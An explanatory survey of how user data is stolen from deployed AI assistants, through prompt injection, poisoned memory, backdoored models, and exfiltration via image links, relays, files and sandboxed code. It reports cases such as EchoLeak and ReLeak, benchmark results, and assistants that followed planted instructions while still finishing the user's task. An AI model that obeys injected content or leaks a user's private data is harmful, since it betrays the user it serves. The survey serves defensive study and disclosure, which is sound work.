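# How attackers could extract user data from deployed conversational AI, through prompts and through training

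## What an assistant holds and who might try to take it

A conversational AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. These assistants are built on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on vast amounts of text to produce plausible text. People first used assistants to answer typed questions, but now also give them files, let them keep notes from earlier conversations, and connect them to email and other accounts. This access makes assistants an obvious target for exfiltration, the computer security term for moving private data to someone who is not entitled to it.

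*Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey by Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), describes an earlier, smaller privacy problem, in which a user typed a question, the model answered, and the exchange left nothing behind. The main worry was that the model might repeat something from its training text, and an operator could guard against leaks by filtering the final answer. That filter is not enough for an assistant that acts for its user, because private data also passes through its search queries, intermediate results and stored notes, often well before any answer appears.

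### The parts of an assistant

For example, an assistant might be able to read its user's mailbox, open web pages, and keep notes about the user between conversations, but not send mail. The user might ask it whether the landlord has replied about the deposit.

This question goes first to ordinary software, which Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calls the harness. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given when it produces a reply. The context opens with a system prompt, in which the operator sets out the assistant's role, followed by the conversation so far, any files the user has uploaded and any stored notes that look relevant. The model then produces a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, in this case to search the mailbox for the landlord's name. The harness holds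 the credentials for the mail account, so it runs the search and adds the messages it finds to the context. The model runs again on the longer text. It may request another message, or a web page that one of the messages links to, and the process repeats until the model writes an answer.

By then the context holds the user's question, several private emails and perhaps a stranger's web page, all in one stream of text. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), attributes many of these systems' weaknesses to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a proposed defence, sorts an email assistant's tools by whether they handle trusted data. It treats the user's contacts and drafts as trusted because the mail program manages them, and received messages and attachments as untrusted because outsiders write them. A mailbox is hard to protect because received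 mail is both private and untrusted.

Memory here means facts that an assistant stores about a user and adds to the context of later conversations. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) explains that these records usually sit in an external database searched by similarity of meaning, and that the main protection is a partition between users' records. The current conversation triggers the search automatically, with no step that the user would notice. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources as past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. A detail from an email can therefore remain stored after the conversation that retrieved it ends. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

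Retrieval works in much the same way, but usually draws on documents that serve many people. The software fetches passages from a store, which in a company might hold contracts or customer records, and adds them to the context to help answer a question. Lahjouji and Colaco find three ways this can expose data. The passages themselves enter the context. Someone who obtains the embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each passage's meaning, can turn them back into text. The scores that rank the passages can reveal whether a particular document is in the store.

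When a user connects an account, most of the data stays where it was, but the assistant can now fetch it. According to OpenAI, an ordinary connection to a Google account does not automatically create a synced index of its contents. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that the permission settings control only when ChatGPT asks before using its access. To remove that access, a user has to disconnect the app or have an administrator disable it. Some users can also create tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so a stranger's email can start the assistant working while the user is doing something else. The task pauses if an action needs approval. Data also moves outward in normal use, because ChatGPT can draw on information from a connected app when it composes a web search, and an enabled app may receive relevant parts of the user's conversations and memories.

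User data can also end up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. All users of the same model share these weights. Ordinary use does not change them, so personal data enters them only through training. OpenAI may train on chats, remembered information and information from apps in personal accounts if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on this data from business and education workspaces. A model can retain specific passages of its training text and later reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. A user can delete a chat or a saved memory from a menu, but NIST notes that removing data exactly from the weights requires retraining the model, at least from an earlier saved version.

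### Four attackers

Anyone who wants this data has to start from some position, and the position decides which of the parts they can touch.

The outsider has no account on the system and, according to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), "controls content, not code". Such an adversary can attack the mailbox assistant by emailing the user or putting text on a web page that the assistant may open. If the model follows this text instead of its user's instructions, the attack is a prompt injection, and it is indirect because the text arrives in content the assistant reads. The paper assumes that injection will sometimes succeed. It treats the model as an untrusted component inside an application that holds real credentials, and examines what the surrounding software then lets through. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a test suite for attacks on memory, uses an email assistant as its example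 and likewise treats the user and the developer as trusted and everything from outside as untrusted.

Another user of the same system has a legitimate account and attacks by typing questions. If the assistant serves a private mailbox, this person can extract little unless the software confuses two users' records. They have a much better chance if the assistant serves an office where everybody shares one document store or one memory. One risk Lahjouji and Colaco list is that something written to memory in one session can appear in a different person's session.

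The attacker may also be the assistant's builder. Several services let people publish customised assistants, for which the builder writes the system prompt and chooses the tools. A dishonest builder can put malicious instructions directly in the system prompt, which the assistant is meant to follow. Tests that assume a trusted developer, such as *Trojan Hippo Bench*, exclude this attacker.

The fourth attacker supplies the model or some of its training data. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an attacker who takes a freely available model, trains it further and publishes it on a sharing site such as Hugging Face as a specialist for some profession. Victims install it themselves and connect it to their own stored data and search tools. The model is useful until a conversation contains a trigger, a condition that activates dormant behaviour. It then fetches what the system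 has stored about the user and sends it out. Such behaviour, when deliberately trained in, is called a backdoor. An attacker who supplies only data needs even less access, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web.

Matsuoka describes two limits to this last threat. A company that hosts an assistant already receives its users' prompts and files, so it needs no backdoor to keep them. A model on a machine with no network connection cannot send anything to its maker, whatever its weights encode.

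### Attacks through prompts and attacks through weights

NIST divides attacks by the stage they target, training or use. For stolen user data, it is more useful to divide them by whether they exploit the model's weights. A prompt-level attack works through text that reaches the model's context and doesn't change the weights. A training-level attack exploits either a harmful behaviour that someone trained into the weights or private text that the weights retain from training.

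The distinction between prompt-level and training-level attacks only roughly matches the four attackers. An outsider or a builder normally works at the prompt level and a supplier at the training level. But when an ordinary user coaxes memorised text out of a model, this counts as a training-level attack even though the user types only prompts, because the data comes from the weights. Persistence does not reliably distinguish the two levels either. A false record in an assistant's memory may lie unused for months and then steer a conversation, much as a backdoor would, while the model remains as its developer released it. The word "poisoning" is also ambiguous, since it can mean planting chosen material in training data or in an assistant's stored data.

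The distinction matters most when cleaning up after an attack. Matsuoka points out that an injected email, a planted memory and a backdoor can all leave the same record of tool calls, so the record alone may not show which of them caused a leak. Replacing the model removes a backdoor in its weights but not a planted memory, and rebuilding the memory store removes the planted memory but not the backdoor. Harmful instructions can also sit in a plugin, a tool's description or a startup file, where checks of the model will miss them.

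### Willison's three conditions

For attacks by outsiders there is a simple test of whether an assistant is exposed. It comes from Simon Willison, a software developer who popularised the term prompt injection in 2022. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned in June of that year against combining three things in one system:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
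- a way to communicate outward that could carry the data off.

The mailbox assistant meets all three, although it cannot send mail. Its email tool supplies the first two. Opening a web page supplies the third, because the request can carry information to a server that somebody else may run. Willison makes the same point about loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

The post supports this with seventeen reports of the problem, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub and GitLab in the weeks before publication. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave rather than by making the model harder to fool. In a later post, Willison argued that removing one of the three conditions is the only reliable protection, and that the route out is generally the easiest to remove.

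In November, Willison (2025) conceded in *New prompt injection papers* that the test deals only with stolen data, while an injected instruction can do other harm, such as making an assistant misuse its tools. He also welcomed Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, which credits his conditions as an inspiration and widens the third to include changing the state of a system. Under Meta's rule, an assistant may have at most two of the three properties within one session, and one that needs all three should not run without supervision. Memory complicates this per-session limit. *Trojan Hippo Bench* describes a threat in which an assistant reads hostile content in one session and the effect comes in a later one, after the content has left the context.

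Some data thefts do not require all three conditions. A colleague who questions a shared assistant gets the data in the reply, so no outward channel is needed. Instructions from the assistant's builder do not arrive as outside content. The user's own innocent words may trigger a backdoored model, so blocking every untrusted email and web page would not help. An attacker can extract text the model memorised in training without using a connected account or a tool.

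Matsuoka gives a longer list that fits backdoors too. Exfiltration requires

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R,

where ∧ means "and". S is access to a secret and T is the activation of the harmful behaviour. A is authority to propose or carry out an action, E is a permitted path outward, and R is someone able to receive the result and decode it. If any one of the five fails, the data does not reach the attacker. The main difference from Willison's list is T. An outsider's email can bring it about, but so can a trigger in an ordinary conversation, and so the list does not depend on where the harmful instruction came from.

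### Grades of evidence

Reports of such attacks range from laboratory exercises to real thefts, and headlines often do not distinguish between the two. Matsuoka, who reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026, grades the evidence by what someone has observed. Three grades cover most of the published work on data theft.

| Grade | What it requires | Example | What the example leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
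| Level A | Researchers build an attack on purpose and measure it under controlled conditions | Back-Reveal, the backdoor in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | Whether it has any real victims, or whether any official model contains such a backdoor |
| Level B | A real product or released model shows the weakness, without proof of malicious intent or of how common it is | EchoLeak, a flaw in a Microsoft product that has since been patched | Whether anyone used it against customers |
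| Level C | A confirmed malicious artefact in circulation, an actual exposure of user information, or a real compromise outside a laboratory | 157 malicious add-ons, known as skills, among 98,380 in two public registries | Whether such add-ons can spread by themselves |

Level D is for claims about a capability or motive that no reproducible observation supports. A separate code, M, marks sources that supply only definitions, methods or context.

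The letters don't rank scientific quality. A Level A experiment may yield a precise attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) without showing whether anyone has ever tried the attack on a real person. ShadowLeak, another Level B case, worked every time in repeated tests on a live service, yet Matsuoka found no confirmed victim. There may still have been victims, since people may not notice that their data was stolen.

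Grades for the separate steps of an attack also do not combine into a grade for the whole attack. Suppose one experiment shows that an email can plant a false record in an assistant's memory, and a separate test on a live product shows that opening a web page can send data out. Together, these results make it credible that someone could steal data from the mailbox assistant in two stages. Under Matsuoka's rule, the whole theft reaches Level C only when somebody observes a real case that runs from the email to the stolen data.

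## Instructions hidden in content the assistant reads

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced and named indirect prompt injection, the method an outsider could use to attack the mailbox assistant. It covers attacks in which the user is the victim, whereas earlier work had assumed that the user was the attacker, trying to get round a chatbot's restrictions or read its system prompt.

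### From a planted email to changed behaviour

The attacker first writes an email that looks ordinary but contains a passage addressed to the assistant. The passage may be visible, or it may be in a part of the message that the mail program does not display but the harness still extracts as text. In this example the email mentions a deposit, so a search about the landlord is likely to find it. The email has no effect until the model reads it.

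The user now asks whether the landlord has replied about the deposit. The search finds three messages, two from the landlord and one from the attacker, and the harness adds all three to the context.

If the planted passage has no effect, the model reports what the landlord wrote. If it works, the model's next tool call is one the attacker wanted, such as a search for messages from the user's bank. Because the assistant has permission to search the mailbox, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the context. A later request, such as one to open a web page, can send some of that text to the attacker. The model can then answer the original question correctly. The user only asked about a deposit, which makes this a zero-click attack.

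In August 2026, Gibney tested a simpler version for the security company Forcepoint (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*). Gibney set the criteria for success in advance, then hid an instruction in an email's formatting code and ran the email through a summariser with no safeguards. The instruction hijacked the summariser in every run. This confirms that the attack can work, but because the summariser was unprotected, it gives little idea of how often the attack would work against a commercial product.

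Greshake and colleagues had already shown that an injection could do more than distort a summary. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models and gave it prepared emails and an address book. One email made the assistant forward the attacker's instructions to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then do the same. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat with a web page containing hidden instructions to get the user's real name. The chatbot got the user to reveal it over several turns of friendly conversation, then offered a link that would have passed it on. The instructions specified only the goal, and the model generated the persuasion strategy without further guidance. The researchers demonstrated these attacks but did not report success rates.

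### One stream for instructions and data

The harness converts the whole context into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented by numbers. The model calculates which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the sequence, and repeats this until it has produced a reply or a tool call. The user's question and the attacker's passage are both inputs to that calculation.

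Harnesses usually mark where the system prompt ends and where a tool's result begins, but these marks are also tokens in the sequence. Training can teach a model to give the user's words more weight than the contents of an email, but this learned tendency may be strong or weak, and nothing in the sequence enforces it.

A conventional program that looks up a customer in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no such separate channel for text it should read but not act on. Greshake and colleagues therefore compare processing retrieved text to running code from an unknown source.

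An ordinary harness cannot easily make up for this. It can check whether the assistant is allowed to search the mailbox, but a tool call doesn't record which sentence in the context led to it. A search for bank statements looks the same whether the user's question or the attacker's email caused it.

Training a model to ignore every instruction outside the user's own message would not help much, because some tasks depend on those instructions. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the landlord needs for the deposit, the necessary instructions are in the landlord's email. *StepGuard* (2026) proposes a defence and uses AgentDyn as one of its benchmarks (standard tests). AgentDyn includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that blocks all third-party instructions will fail some of the user's tasks. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction depends on who wrote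 it and what the user has authorised, and the wording may not show either.

### How researchers count a success

Calculating an attack success rate requires deciding which attempts count as achieving the attacker's goal. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automates that decision.

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office suite with email, calendar and files; a team chat on Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has invented data and working tools. A user task might be to count the day's appointments. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending a security code from the inbox to an outside address. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The office suite has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 pairs, and the other three settings bring the total to 629.

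After each run, a fixed piece of code inspects the simulated accounts, for example to see whether an email has gone to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over using a second language model as judge, because an injection that fools the assistant might fool the judge too. They report three figures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the assistant completes when nobody attacks it;
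- utility under attack, the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met.

The first two are needed because an assistant that refused to do anything would have a perfect security score.

Results from 2024 varied greatly with the setting. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where the attacker controlled much of the text the tools returned. One travel attack required the assistant to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information. The model often did one of the two, but never both. More capable models were generally easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked.

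AgentDojo soon became the usual benchmark for testing defences, and it has grown to over 900 combinations of user and injection tasks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *StepGuard* (August 2026) still uses it to test a defence in which a second model checks tool calls before the harness runs them.

### Personal data seen along the way

In AgentDojo's original leak cases, the stolen data was in content connected to the attack, such as a security code that had arrived by email. An assistant sees much more than that during a task, and *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei et al., 2025) tested whether an injection could make the assistant leak any of it.

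One study used AgentDojo's simulated bank, which has 16 user tasks, and injected a request to email some of the customer's details to an outside address. One version of the request asked for the account balance and address, another asked for only the password, and two others asked for the password plus one or two other details. Most of the six models had an average attack success rate of about 20%, while Llama 4 reached 40%.

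Those averages combine very different rates for different kinds of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked the balance and address in 93% of cases. When asked for the password alone, every model except Llama 4 withheld it every time. When asked for the password and one other detail, the models often sent only the other detail. GPT-3.5 Turbo released the password in three of the 16 tasks and Llama 4 in two, while the other models never did. When asked for the password and two other details, most of the models leaked the password at least occasionally. Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training made the models cautious about passwords in particular. That training evidently gave home addresses much less protection.

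They then wrote 32 more banking tasks and ran GPT-4o on all 48, where the attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average. Tasks that retrieved account information or dealt with authorisation leaked more than tasks that moved money, perhaps because the injected request resembled what the assistant was already doing. One defence, repeating the user's request after every tool result, had stopped all the attacks on the original 16 tasks but was much less effective on the 48.

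The models in this study are now old, and the attacker knew more about the system than an outsider normally would, so the study's percentages are a poor guide to current products. The difference between its results for passwords and for other personal data is more informative, because most data in a mailbox is not labelled as secret.

### INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October, tested 19 models on longer jobs. The assistant works at a command line in an isolated environment, giving one command at a time. The 40 tasks include fixing a bug and organising files. Nguyen and colleagues wrote 56 attacks and planted them in things the assistant would read while working, including files, file names, settings and program output. Eleven of the attacks try to steal data, and the others try to alter files, gain extra privileges, damage the system or install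 malicious software. They tested each attack only on compatible tasks, which produced 26,220 runs without added defences.

Nguyen and colleagues scored each run in two ways. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the record of the run and judge whether the planted text had influenced the assistant's actions or decisions. They also used fixed rules to detect traces such as a request to the attacker's server or a changed credentials file. The mean success rate was 19.6% according to the model and 15.4% according to the rules.

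The two methods count somewhat different things. If an assistant starts the attacker's task but does not finish it, the judge records a success and the rules usually do not. The rules can also record a success by mistake when the user's own task calls for a similar command. The judge also makes mistakes. In a sample weighted towards disputed runs, human annotators found 60 runs in which the assistant had complied with the attacker, and the judge had missed 24 of them.

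Six of the models show how much the results vary:

| Model | Attack success, judge | Attack success, rules | User's task completed under attack, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 42.5% |

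By the judge's count, rates ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9%. A spending cap cut Sonnet 4.6's runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating its low rate as evidence of robustness. The next lowest rate was 8.4%, for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano.

GPT-5 is the most worrying case for users because it often carried out planted instructions as if they were a necessary part of the job, and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. Someone who checked only the finished work would usually have found nothing wrong. Outright refusals were rare, at 1% or less for every model. General ability was also a poor predictor of resistance, since a model's score on a standard knowledge test correlated only weakly with how often attacks on it succeeded.

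These rates depend heavily on the surrounding software. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of them (22.4%) succeeded again. The 19.6% average therefore doesn't estimate how often an email would defeat a commercial mailbox assistant. Most of the attacks were also not aimed at stealing data, and the models ranged from the old GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 but included none of the strongest available when the paper appeared.

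### Fixed wordings and repeated attempts

Each attack in INFUSE has a fixed template, but a real attacker whose message fails can write a different one, and small changes can matter a great deal. In the AgentDojo experiments, a message that addressed GPT-4o by the name of a rival model succeeded in 23.7% of cases, compared with 45.8% for one that called it "the model". Debenedetti and colleagues also tried four wordings on every case and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. This raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points over the best single wording. The size of the gain depends on the test, and Alizadeh and colleagues gained only 2.5 points with the same method.

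All four wordings were generic. An adaptive attack, designed around a known defence, may do considerably better. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails against others. A filter could score perfectly on a fixed benchmark just by recognising its phrases. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition, reported by Dziemian and colleagues in 2026, in which over 8,000 attacks succeeded across 41 scenarios, including some against each of the 13 models tested.

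Benchmarks can also overstate the danger. AgentDojo puts the attacker's text where the assistant will come across it during the task, but an email planted in a real attack may never turn up in a search.

Attackers can also simply try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

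1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The attempts could be a hundred emails to one person or one email to each of a hundred people. In the second case, the 63% is the chance that at least one recipient falls victim, and each recipient's own risk is 1%. If the success rate is cut from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker needs about ten times as many messages for the same chance. That helps more against someone who targets one mailbox than against someone who can send millions of emails.

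An attacker's repeated attempts are often not independent. Suppose one wording in a hundred always works against a certain assistant and the other 99 never do. A wording picked at random has a 1% chance of success. Sending that same wording a hundred times leaves the chance at 1%, because every copy gets the same result. Picking a wording at random for each of a hundred emails raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 63%.

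Real systems can behave like either case. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, so an identical repeat would tend to give the same result. Many users also share the same model and filters, so an email may succeed or fail against nearly all of them alike. The probability of success also changes over time, rising if the attacker learns from failures and falling if the operator notices the first attempts and blocks the rest.

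### Injections on the open web

Real attempts are easiest to look for on the public web, since anyone can download large archives of it. In April 2026, Google's security team published *AI threats in the wild*, which searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. The team looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, and many of the first matches were articles about the topic. The team used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent behind each match, and people checked the results.

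Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to make AI systems recommend a business, guidance on how to summarise a page, or efforts to keep AI systems away. Google found only a small number that aimed to steal data, and these were crude. The example it published was a website author's experiment. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, so it is unclear how many there were. The archive also leaves out most social media.

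*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive, which confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The sites' own operators had placed around 80% of them, often to disrupt or identify automated visitors. Two other search services brought the total to about 15,300, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of these. Because the search relied on known phrases, it would have missed an injection written as ordinary prose.

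Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing injections. At most 8% of the injections worked when the model received the page as plain text, and smaller models were the most susceptible. When the page kept its original structure, between 0.2% and 1.1% worked. The trials measured whether models followed the planted instructions, few of which were instructions to steal anything.

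Security companies have described the situation in stronger terms. Also in April 2026, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presented ten injections that Forcepoint had found on live websites. One was meant to obtain a secret API key, a credential that lets software use an online service. Others were meant to obtain payments, delete files or advertise the site. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique. The pages do show that people have planted such instructions, but the post identifies no assistant that followed them and no victim. A month earlier, Palo Alto Networks' *Fooling AI Agents* had described a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer. The company knew of no confirmed case of this working against a reviewer in use. Both companies sell protection against such attacks.

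Under Matsuoka's grading, a malicious page in circulation can be Level C evidence of an attempted attack. Confirming a theft would require evidence that an assistant with access to private data read the page, followed its instructions and sent the data to someone who received it. None of these four reports contains such a case, but one could easily have gone undetected, because a scan of web pages does not cover private inboxes or record what an assistant did after reading a page.

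## How the data gets out

An attacker's email can make the mailbox assistant search for its user's bank statements, but the attacker also needs a way to move them from the conversation to somewhere the attacker can read them. Developers rarely give an assistant an unrestricted way to send data to strangers, so most of the published attacks used a feature that existed for another purpose, such as showing a picture or installing software.

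### Images and links in the reply

Many assistants write their replies in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat page turns into headings, links and images. Markdown identifies an image by its web address, and the user's browser requests the image from that address as soon as the reply appears. The server that receives the request can record the whole address. If an injection gets the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and includes private text, the browser sends that text to the attacker without a click. A link can carry data in the same way, but only if the user follows it.

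The first chat pages displayed any image a reply contained. Reports from 2023, beginning with the ChatGPT case that April, showed that this could cause harm even when only the user saw the reply. Willison's collection *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, which runs into 2026, still describes image leaks as a common form of the attack.

Vendors responded by restricting where images could come from. A web page can give the browser a Content Security Policy, which lists the sites the browser may load images and other material from. The attacker's server is not on the list, so the browser never requests the image. Some products also remove outside links from a reply before the user sees it.

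Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, had both of these protections by early 2025. It answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mail, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but an outsider can add text to the material it searches by emailing one of them. Microsoft therefore also ran classifiers, smaller models meant to catch prompt injections before they reached the main model.

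*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Security got past all three. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) started with an email from outside the target company. The classifiers let it through because its instructions seemed to be written for the human recipient. For the same reason, Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect. The email covered many routine office subjects so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. The link filter recognised the usual syntax for links and images but missed an equivalent one.

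That left the browser's allow-list of about thirty entries, mostly Microsoft's own domains. The researchers searched it for a service that would forward requests elsewhere. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that required nothing from the victim. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Teams server contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address.

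The attacker could extract anything in Copilot's context this way, including earlier messages and retrieved documents. The attacker could also keep Copilot from citing the email as a source, which removed the one sign an attentive user might have noticed. As far as Ravia's team knew, no administrator setting would have stopped the attack. The team reported the flaw in January 2025 and published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

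Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI product that led to concrete damage. Willison (2025), in a post of the same name, calls it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. The attack did send data out by a known route, but it was new in how little it needed from the victim. By Ravia's account, earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the hostile material or could extract only limited kinds of data.

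Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot a year later, this time through its company search page. The attack required one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Text inside the link reached Copilot as if the victim had typed it. The page's designers intended that text to be a search phrase, but Copilot also followed instructions in it. It searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address.

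Microsoft's safeguard against this converted any active formatting in a reply to plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. Browsers display a reply as it arrives, so the browser had already requested the image by then. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the allow-list. A Bing image-search function then requested the image from the attacker's server, and that request delivered the data.

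The demonstration extracted only the subject line of an email, but subject lines often contain login codes, which can be enough to break into another account. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers in early June 2026, and ThreatCluster's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data* notes that Varonis disclosed only a proof of concept. Varonis recommends that developers clean a reply as the browser displays it, and treat any permitted site that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible way for data to get out.

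Besides images, a browser can also run web pages that ChatGPT writes. In February 2026 OpenAI added a preview that runs them in an isolated part of the chat page. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is intended to prevent hidden instructions from sending data to strangers. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point found that crafted content in the preview could get chat data out even with Lockdown Mode on. Schock (2026), in *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode soll umgehbar gewesen sein*, relying on another outlet's report, dates OpenAI's fix to 18 September and Check Point's publication to 5 November. Both articles describe a demonstration by researchers, not a theft from real users.

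### ReLeak and a year of fixes

On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak published three more zero-click attack chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, and BleepingComputer, a security news site, also reported them. The team became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025.

Each chain began as EchoLeak had, with an unread email from outside that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary work question. Microsoft's classifiers blocked none of the three. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the exits and the dates of the fixes:

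| Exit | How the data left | Catalogue number | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that Copilot runs | The code sent data straight to an outside server | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |
| Files that Copilot creates | Microsoft's background processing followed a link inside a saved file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Images in the reply | Bing passed the browser's request on to the attacker's server | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |

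The least obvious route is through a saved file. Copilot could save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in its address. The user didn't have to open the document, because Microsoft's servers processed it and contacted the address. A Content Security Policy could not have stopped this, since it only controls what the user's browser loads.

Copilot runs Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access. Microsoft rated the flaw that let data out of this sandbox Critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft had documented the network block, so a customer who read the documentation would have believed that data could not leave this way.

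Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. The fix for the code exit therefore took between four and just over seven weeks, and the fix for images between 12 and 16. Microsoft made all three changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knows of no attacks that used the flaws.

In ReLeak, as in EchoLeak, an outsider's email could reach the model and direct it, and the classifiers failed to stop it. Images could also still carry data out, now relayed through Bing instead of Teams. ReLeak's other two methods of getting data out relied on Copilot's ability to write files and run code, neither of which EchoLeak had used. Faisal concludes that each ability Copilot gained became a new way for data to leave.

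Weeks after the June fix for SearchLeak, Cato told Microsoft about another leak through Bing. The fix covered the search page, but attackers could evidently still use Bing, a permitted destination, to relay data from elsewhere in the product. The published descriptions do not show whether both attacks used the same Bing function.

Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made", but it sells protection for AI systems and so has a reason to say this. The dates and the vendor's fixes support a narrower claim, that the weakness persisted through a year of fixes. They do not show that Copilot had become easier to attack. The same specialists examined it both times, and they had already reported several chains in 2025. According to NEXO CAUSAL's *ReLeak* (2026), a summary of BleepingComputer's article, the team also used AI agents to probe Copilot and refine new methods. Better tools could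 produce more findings even if the product was improving.

### Web requests made by the assistant

Data could leave the mailbox assistant through its ability to open web pages. Anthropic designed Claude's web-fetching tool so that opening a page could not carry data out. In the ordinary Claude app, the context can contain memories of the user's past conversations, which an injection could try to steal. The obvious attack is to tell the model to add those details to a web address and open it, but Claude's tool refused any address that the model had composed itself. The harness enforced this rule, so it held even when an injection had completely fooled the model. Willison tested the tool in September 2025 and thought well of it.

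Claude's web-fetching tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a web search had returned, as well as links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul, a researcher, saw that allowing those links left a gap, and Willison described the resulting attack in July 2026. Paul's site gave Claude a series of ready-made links and a false explanation of why it needed to follow certain ones. Claude didn't write any of the addresses itself, but Paul could see which links it opened and learned the user's name, home city and employer from them.

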